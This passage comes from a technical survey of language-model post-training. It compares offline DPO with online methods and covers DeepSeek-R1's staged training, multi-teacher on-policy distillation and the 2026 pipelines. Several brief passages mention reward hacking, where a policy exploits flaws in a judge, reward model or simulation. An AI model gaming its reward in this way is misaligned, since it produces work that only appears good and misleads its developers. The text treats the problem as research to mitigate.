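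Offline training avoids this loop. If an AI judge labelled the dataset, the policy can still learn the judge's mistakes, but it can't keep submitting new answers until it finds ones that fool the judge. The drawback is that the policy gets no feedback on its new answers during training.

Cost is a stronger reason to stay offline for some tasks than for others. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web. In their test of online training, 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. Bursts of searches also risked hitting the search provider's limits. The team instead trained Qwen3-8B offline, using SFT on 33,000 recorded research sessions and then DPO on about 21,000 preference pairs.

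OffSeeker scored 26.6 on BrowseComp-ZH, a test of hard web searches in Chinese, while WebSailor-32B, a larger agent trained with online reinforcement learning, scored 25.5. DPO improved the SFT model on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The team also released the data.

Other agents in the same comparison weaken the case against online training. WebExplorer-8B, which used reinforcement learning, scored 31.8 on BrowseComp-ZH, though OffSeeker beat it on three of the other five benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised the score of WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, from 28.3 to 44.1, but DeepDive-9B slipped from 15.7 to 15.1. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the model and the training.

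OffSeeker is also only partly offline, because its own SFT model generated the research sessions in the DPO pairs, which a language model then scored. The pairs were on-policy when DPO began, much as in one round of iterative DPO. Zhou and colleagues count the search cost of training as zero, but collecting the data also required searches. The searches for 33,000 sessions could cost up to about $370 at their estimates of about 11 tool calls per question and $1 per thousand searches, excluding failed attempts and the DPO data. The saving comes mainly from reusing the data, so it is greatest for teams that download it or run many experiments.

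Offline training is also easier to reproduce. Other researchers can train on the same pairs and change one setting at a time, whereas a live search may return different pages next month. An online team can save every answer and label for others to examine, but replaying those records doesn't repeat the experiment. When Tang and colleagues replayed an online run, losing one or two batches was enough to make the results diverge. A different starting model would also have written different answers.

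A fixed dataset is also easier to audit. Before the model trains on it, a team can search it for private information, remove bad labels and have specialists check sensitive topics. Iterative DPO allows much of this if the team stops to inspect each round's pairs, but fully online DPO leaves almost no time for it. The team still has to test the trained model, since auditing the pairs doesn't cover answers outside the data.

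Hu and colleagues give three reasons to keep studying offline methods. The first is that most comparisons that favour online training used DPO or similar losses, so a better offline loss might change the result. For example, Xu and colleagues criticised DPO for not using prompts without labelled answers, but one version of EXPO, the method Hu and colleagues propose, can use them. Another version scored 20.3% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.7% for DPO. That 3.6-point gain is smaller than the 8.8 points Dong and colleagues gained by moving from offline to iterative DPO, though the two experiments used different set-ups.

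Their second reason is that many researchers who recommend online training still use DPO-like losses on the new samples, so improvements to offline losses may help there too. This is a good reason to study the losses, but it doesn't favour a fixed dataset. The third is that offline training is simpler, may have convergence guarantees, and suits prototypes and teams with few resources. This is the hardest to answer, because a small team may never gain enough from an online system to justify building it. Iterative DPO reduces the work by keeping generation and training separate, but the team still needs a scorer it can trust on new answers.

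Finally, an agent that can send emails, change medical records or buy things could do harm while generating its training samples. Recorded examples let it learn without acting. Developers can often simulate the task instead, which is better if the simulation is realistic because the agent can learn from its own mistakes. If the simulation is poor, the agent may learn to exploit its flaws, much as a policy exploits a judge.

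## Large-scale reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, 2025 to 2026

In late 2024, reinforcement learning was usually a fairly short training stage after DPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it the main stage in R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, and left DPO out. Other developers followed, and in 2026 several began training separate specialist models with reinforcement learning and combining their skills in one model.

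### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes R1-Zero, an experiment that applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without SFT. A program scored each answer only on whether the result was correct and the reasoning was between the required tags. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers also grew much longer, as the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

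R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and its training had covered little besides reasoning. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages:

1. SFT on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. GRPO on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. SFT on reasoning answers selected by rejection sampling, mixed with writing and other general tasks.
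4. GRPO on all kinds of prompts, with a program scoring the reasoning problems and reward models scoring the rest.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
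| Arena-Hard (chat) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems in stage 2 improved mathematics a lot but chat only a little. Most of the later gain in chat came in stage 4, which added preference-based rewards.

R1's recipe still used preference pairs, but only to train a reward model. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, compared each pair of answers four times in random order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. These comparisons used Arena-Hard's judging format, so the gain on that benchmark may overstate the improvement. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of stage 4's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

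### Why checkable tasks favour fresh samples

A program that compares a final answer with the known result works equally well on old and new answers, so online training with such a checker avoids the reward-model errors described in the previous section. DeepSeek cited these errors and the compute needed for retraining as reasons not to use learned reward models on reasoning tasks.

A fixed dataset may also lack useful reasoning. DeepSeek argued that human-written solutions often leave out the steps where a person doubts and checks a result. DPO on such solutions would give no direct signal to write those steps, whereas R1-Zero's training rewarded them whenever they appeared in a successful attempt. The model still had to produce such attempts occasionally on its own. Its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, so reinforcement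 learning may have strengthened patterns the model had already learned.

Fresh samples matter most for finding good reasoning in the first place. Once R1 could reason well, DeepSeek trained smaller models on its outputs, and these reasoned better than the ordinary chat versions of the same models.

DeepSeek did not report training R1 with online DPO, so R1's results don't show that GRPO's loss is better than DPO's. Lanchantin and colleagues later found that GRPO and online DPO did about equally well on mathematics with the same checker. Some of R1's training samples came from an earlier version of the model, because the model wrote 8,192 answers at a time and DeepSeek divided them into 16 updates. This corresponds to a refresh interval of 16 steps in semi-online DPO. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model every 400 steps, much as Pang and colleagues did between rounds of iterative DPO.

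### Training one model from several specialists

By 2026, developers wanted one model that could solve mathematics problems, fix software, search the web and hold a conversation. Lambert and Timbers say that when one reinforcement-learning run mixes such tasks, progress on some eventually comes at the expense of others. Training a specialist model for each task is easier, and separate teams can work in parallel.

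Xiaomi introduced a way to combine the specialists in January 2026, in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Its method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), trains a student model on its own answers, with the specialists as teachers. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the steps:

1. Train a general model with SFT.
2. Make several copies, and train each with reinforcement learning on one domain. These become the teachers, and their weights no longer change.
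3. Start the student from the same SFT model and have it answer a batch of prompts from all the domains.
4. Give each answer to the teacher for that domain. The teacher reads it and calculates, at each position, how likely it would have been to write each possible next token.
5. Update the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, then sample new answers.

The loss at each position is the reverse KL divergence, summed over the possible next tokens v:

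Σ π_student(v) · log(π_student(v) / π_teacher(v))

Suppose the student's partial answer to the earlier train problem is "From 9:40 to 11:15 is 1 hour and". The student gives "35" and "45" a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

A simpler version uses only the token that the student wrote, with log(π_teacher / π_student) as its advantage in a PPO or GRPO update. The advantage is log(0.1/0.5), or −1.6, for "45" and log(0.9/0.5), or +0.6, for "35". It is zero for earlier tokens that the teacher and student were equally likely to write, so the update concentrates on the mistake.

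*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that scoring single tokens makes the gradient noisy and often destabilises training, so DeepSeek used the full sum over the vocabulary. Storing a probability for each of about 128,000 tokens at every position would take too much memory. Instead, DeepSeek stored the teacher's last hidden state, which has 7,168 numbers in its larger model, and recalculated the probabilities when needed.

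### Token scores, pairs and single rewards

A DPO pair shows only which of two whole answers is better. The update applies the same weight to every token in the pair, so it also lowers the probability of correct steps that came before a mistake. GRPO also gives one advantage to a whole answer, and the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores each token of a 1,000-token answer separately, and the student can learn from a problem it has never solved.

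Those scores measure only how closely the model matches its teacher, and the teacher may be wrong. Xiaomi's default method therefore added an ordinary reward for the finished answer. Upstage did not add one, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the divergence from the teachers as the entire training objective.

Under ideal conditions, distillation has the same target as RLHF. As the first section showed, the RLHF objective for a prompt equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_best). If a teacher has reached the best policy for its reward, a student that minimises its reverse KL divergence from that teacher also maximises this objective. Offline DPO trains towards π_best on recorded pairs, while on-policy distillation compares the student, on its own answers, with a teacher already trained towards π_best. In practice, teachers fall short of the optimum, and the usual token-level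 gradient ignores how an early token affects the rest of the answer because it treats the text so far as fixed.

Distribution shift can still cause problems because the teacher has to score text it did not generate. Ma and colleagues found that deriving the teachers and the student from the same SFT model was critical for stable training. According to the *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report*, NVIDIA added a short round of SFT before distillation to bring the student's answers closer to text the teachers might generate.

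### Evidence that distillation works

Ma and colleagues compared ways of combining three specialists in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. In the table, IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether it can repair real software. The overall score is averaged over the three domains and scaled so that the SFT model scores 0 and the specialists score 1.

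| Method | AIME 2026 | IFBench | SWE-bench Verified | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT model | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0 |
| Specialist for each domain | 63.7 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 63.8 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 0.88 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 61.9 | 77.1 | 47.8 | 0.78 |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 63.4 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 0.82 |
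| Average of the specialists' weights | 59.6 | 53.7 | 39.6 | 0.33 |
| Sum of the specialists' weight changes | 64.0 | 78.2 | 48.8 | 0.86 |
| MOPD | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 0.94 |

MOPD came closest to the specialists overall. When the researchers trained on one domain after another, performance in mathematics got worse during the software stage, which supports the concern about conflicts between domains. But training on all the domains together did nearly as well as MOPD. The difference was 0.2 points in mathematics and 1.1 in instruction-following, averaged over two benchmarks each, and 1.6 points in software, or 8 tasks out of 500.

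MOPD also reached the specialists' level in instruction-following and software after 25,000 to 30,000 samples per domain, while joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 to come close. These counts leave out the samples used to train the specialists, so they don't show that MOPD needs fewer samples overall.

Other work suggests that the student may not need to write the answers itself. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study by Xie and colleagues (a different team from the one behind XPO), which found that well-tuned distillation on off-policy text matched MOPD. Merging the specialists' weights recovered most of the gains. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calculates the merged weights directly, one layer at a time, from a few hundred answers by each specialist. The merged model was more accurate on average than either of its sources. Both findings apply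 to specialists that share a base model, as they usually do in MOPD.

Merging the specialists can instead provide a better starting point for distillation. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) merges them first, then distils mainly on problems that they solve and the student fails. With six specialists in text and images, the student recovered 97.0% of their average gain, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method.

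Xiaomi's 309-billion-parameter student model beat the specialist teacher on five of the seven benchmarks that had one. On AIME 2025, for example, it scored 94.1% against the teacher's 93.9%. On the web-search benchmark BrowseComp, it rose from 42.5 to 45.4, less than a third of the way to the teacher's 51.7. Xiaomi did not train a second full-sized model with one of the other methods for comparison.

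How much the teachers slow training depends on the hardware. Xiaomi ran each teacher as a separate service that processed finished answers while the student was still generating others, and measured almost no delay. Solar Open 2 had twelve teachers with 250 billion parameters each, which could not all fit on its GPUs at once, so training paused while the system loaded the right teacher.

### The pipelines of 2026

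| Model | Main stages after the first SFT | Training on preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi, January) | Specialists, then MOPD | A language model marks answers against written criteria |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, January) | Reinforcement learning on text and images together | Judge models with several sets of criteria |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai, February) | Reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general use, then distillation | Rules, reward models, judge models and human-written answers |
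| DeepSeek-V4 (April) | Specialists, then distillation from more than ten teachers | The policy judges answers against written criteria |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA, June) | Reinforcement learning, specialists, then two rounds of MOPD | One specialist learns from a judge's comparisons |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft, June) | Three specialists, SFT on their answers, then reinforcement learning | – |

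The reports on the first five models don't describe a stage that trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Lambert and Timbers' outline of MAI-Thinking-1 doesn't mention one either. Olmo 3, from late 2025, is the most recent recipe in their survey with a DPO stage.

These developers use distillation in different ways. *GLM-5* uses checkpoints from the model's own earlier stages as teachers, to restore skills that later stages had damaged. Because the teacher supplies the advantage, the team needed only one answer per prompt, compared with 32 in its reasoning stage. DeepSeek replaced a final stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation. NVIDIA repeated distillation, adding new teachers and updating old ones in the second round, according to its *Nemotron 3 Ultra* training guide. MAI-Thinking-1 and Kimi K2.5 were trained without it.

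Later in the year, *Micius-Flash* (2026) described distillation from four teachers with a forward KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's. Xiaomi's next model, MiMo-V2.5, had a frozen copy of the student among its teachers, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026). Much like the reference model in DPO, the copy keeps the student from drifting on prompts where the other teachers would push it toward unfamiliar outputs.

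### Preferences without a checker

Developers still need human preferences, or an imitation of them, to train models for tone, writing and general helpfulness. Most of the 2026 reports describe using a generative reward model, which is a language model that assesses an answer in words before scoring it, often against a rubric (a list of criteria). Reinforcement learning then uses this score in the same way as a checker's score.

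The GLM-5 team combined several kinds of reward because each has a weakness. Rules are precise but cover little. Ordinary reward models give more consistent scores than generative ones but are easier to exploit. The team also showed the model expert human answers, because models trained only on model-written text tend to become wordy and formulaic. Moonshot used several rubrics for different kinds of task to make reward hacking harder, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026).

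DeepSeek stopped using ordinary reward models for V4. The model being trained also judges its own answers, and reinforcement learning improves both the answers and the judging. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small set of human annotations. This resembles Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding models, except that DeepSeek also trains the judging directly. Self-rewarding models can miss their own errors, and V4 may too, so people still need to read some of its answers.

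NVIDIA's recipe stays closest to preference pairs. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes a chat specialist that writes 16 answers to each prompt and learns only from a judge model's comparisons between them. The student model then learns from this specialist through distillation. Two years earlier, NVIDIA had trained Nemotron-4 directly on preference pairs with DPO and a related loss.

Developers of several later models also treated preferences as one specialty among others. Solar Open 2's twelve specialists include one for human preference and one for safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two specialists, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. A developer could train such a specialist with DPO, because the student needs only the specialist's token probabilities.

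Distillation doesn't always preserve these qualities. MiMo-V2-Flash had no better teacher for open-ended chat than the student itself. Its score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts rose from 50.0 to 54.1 during distillation, but its creative-writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

### What remained of the move to online DPO

Every pipeline in the table keeps the earlier shift to training on samples from the current model or a recent copy of it, but these recipes dropped the DPO loss. This may have been largely for convenience. When a checker or judge scores each answer separately, GRPO can use all the answers without pairing them, and developers can apply the same algorithm to mathematics, software and chat.

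The reports don't show that online DPO would have done worse. Lambert and Timbers' survey also includes no recent recipe from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the decline of DPO is documented mainly for developers that publish their methods. Some of those developers might still have gained from a DPO stage before reinforcement learning, as Olmo 3 did in Ettinger and colleagues' test.
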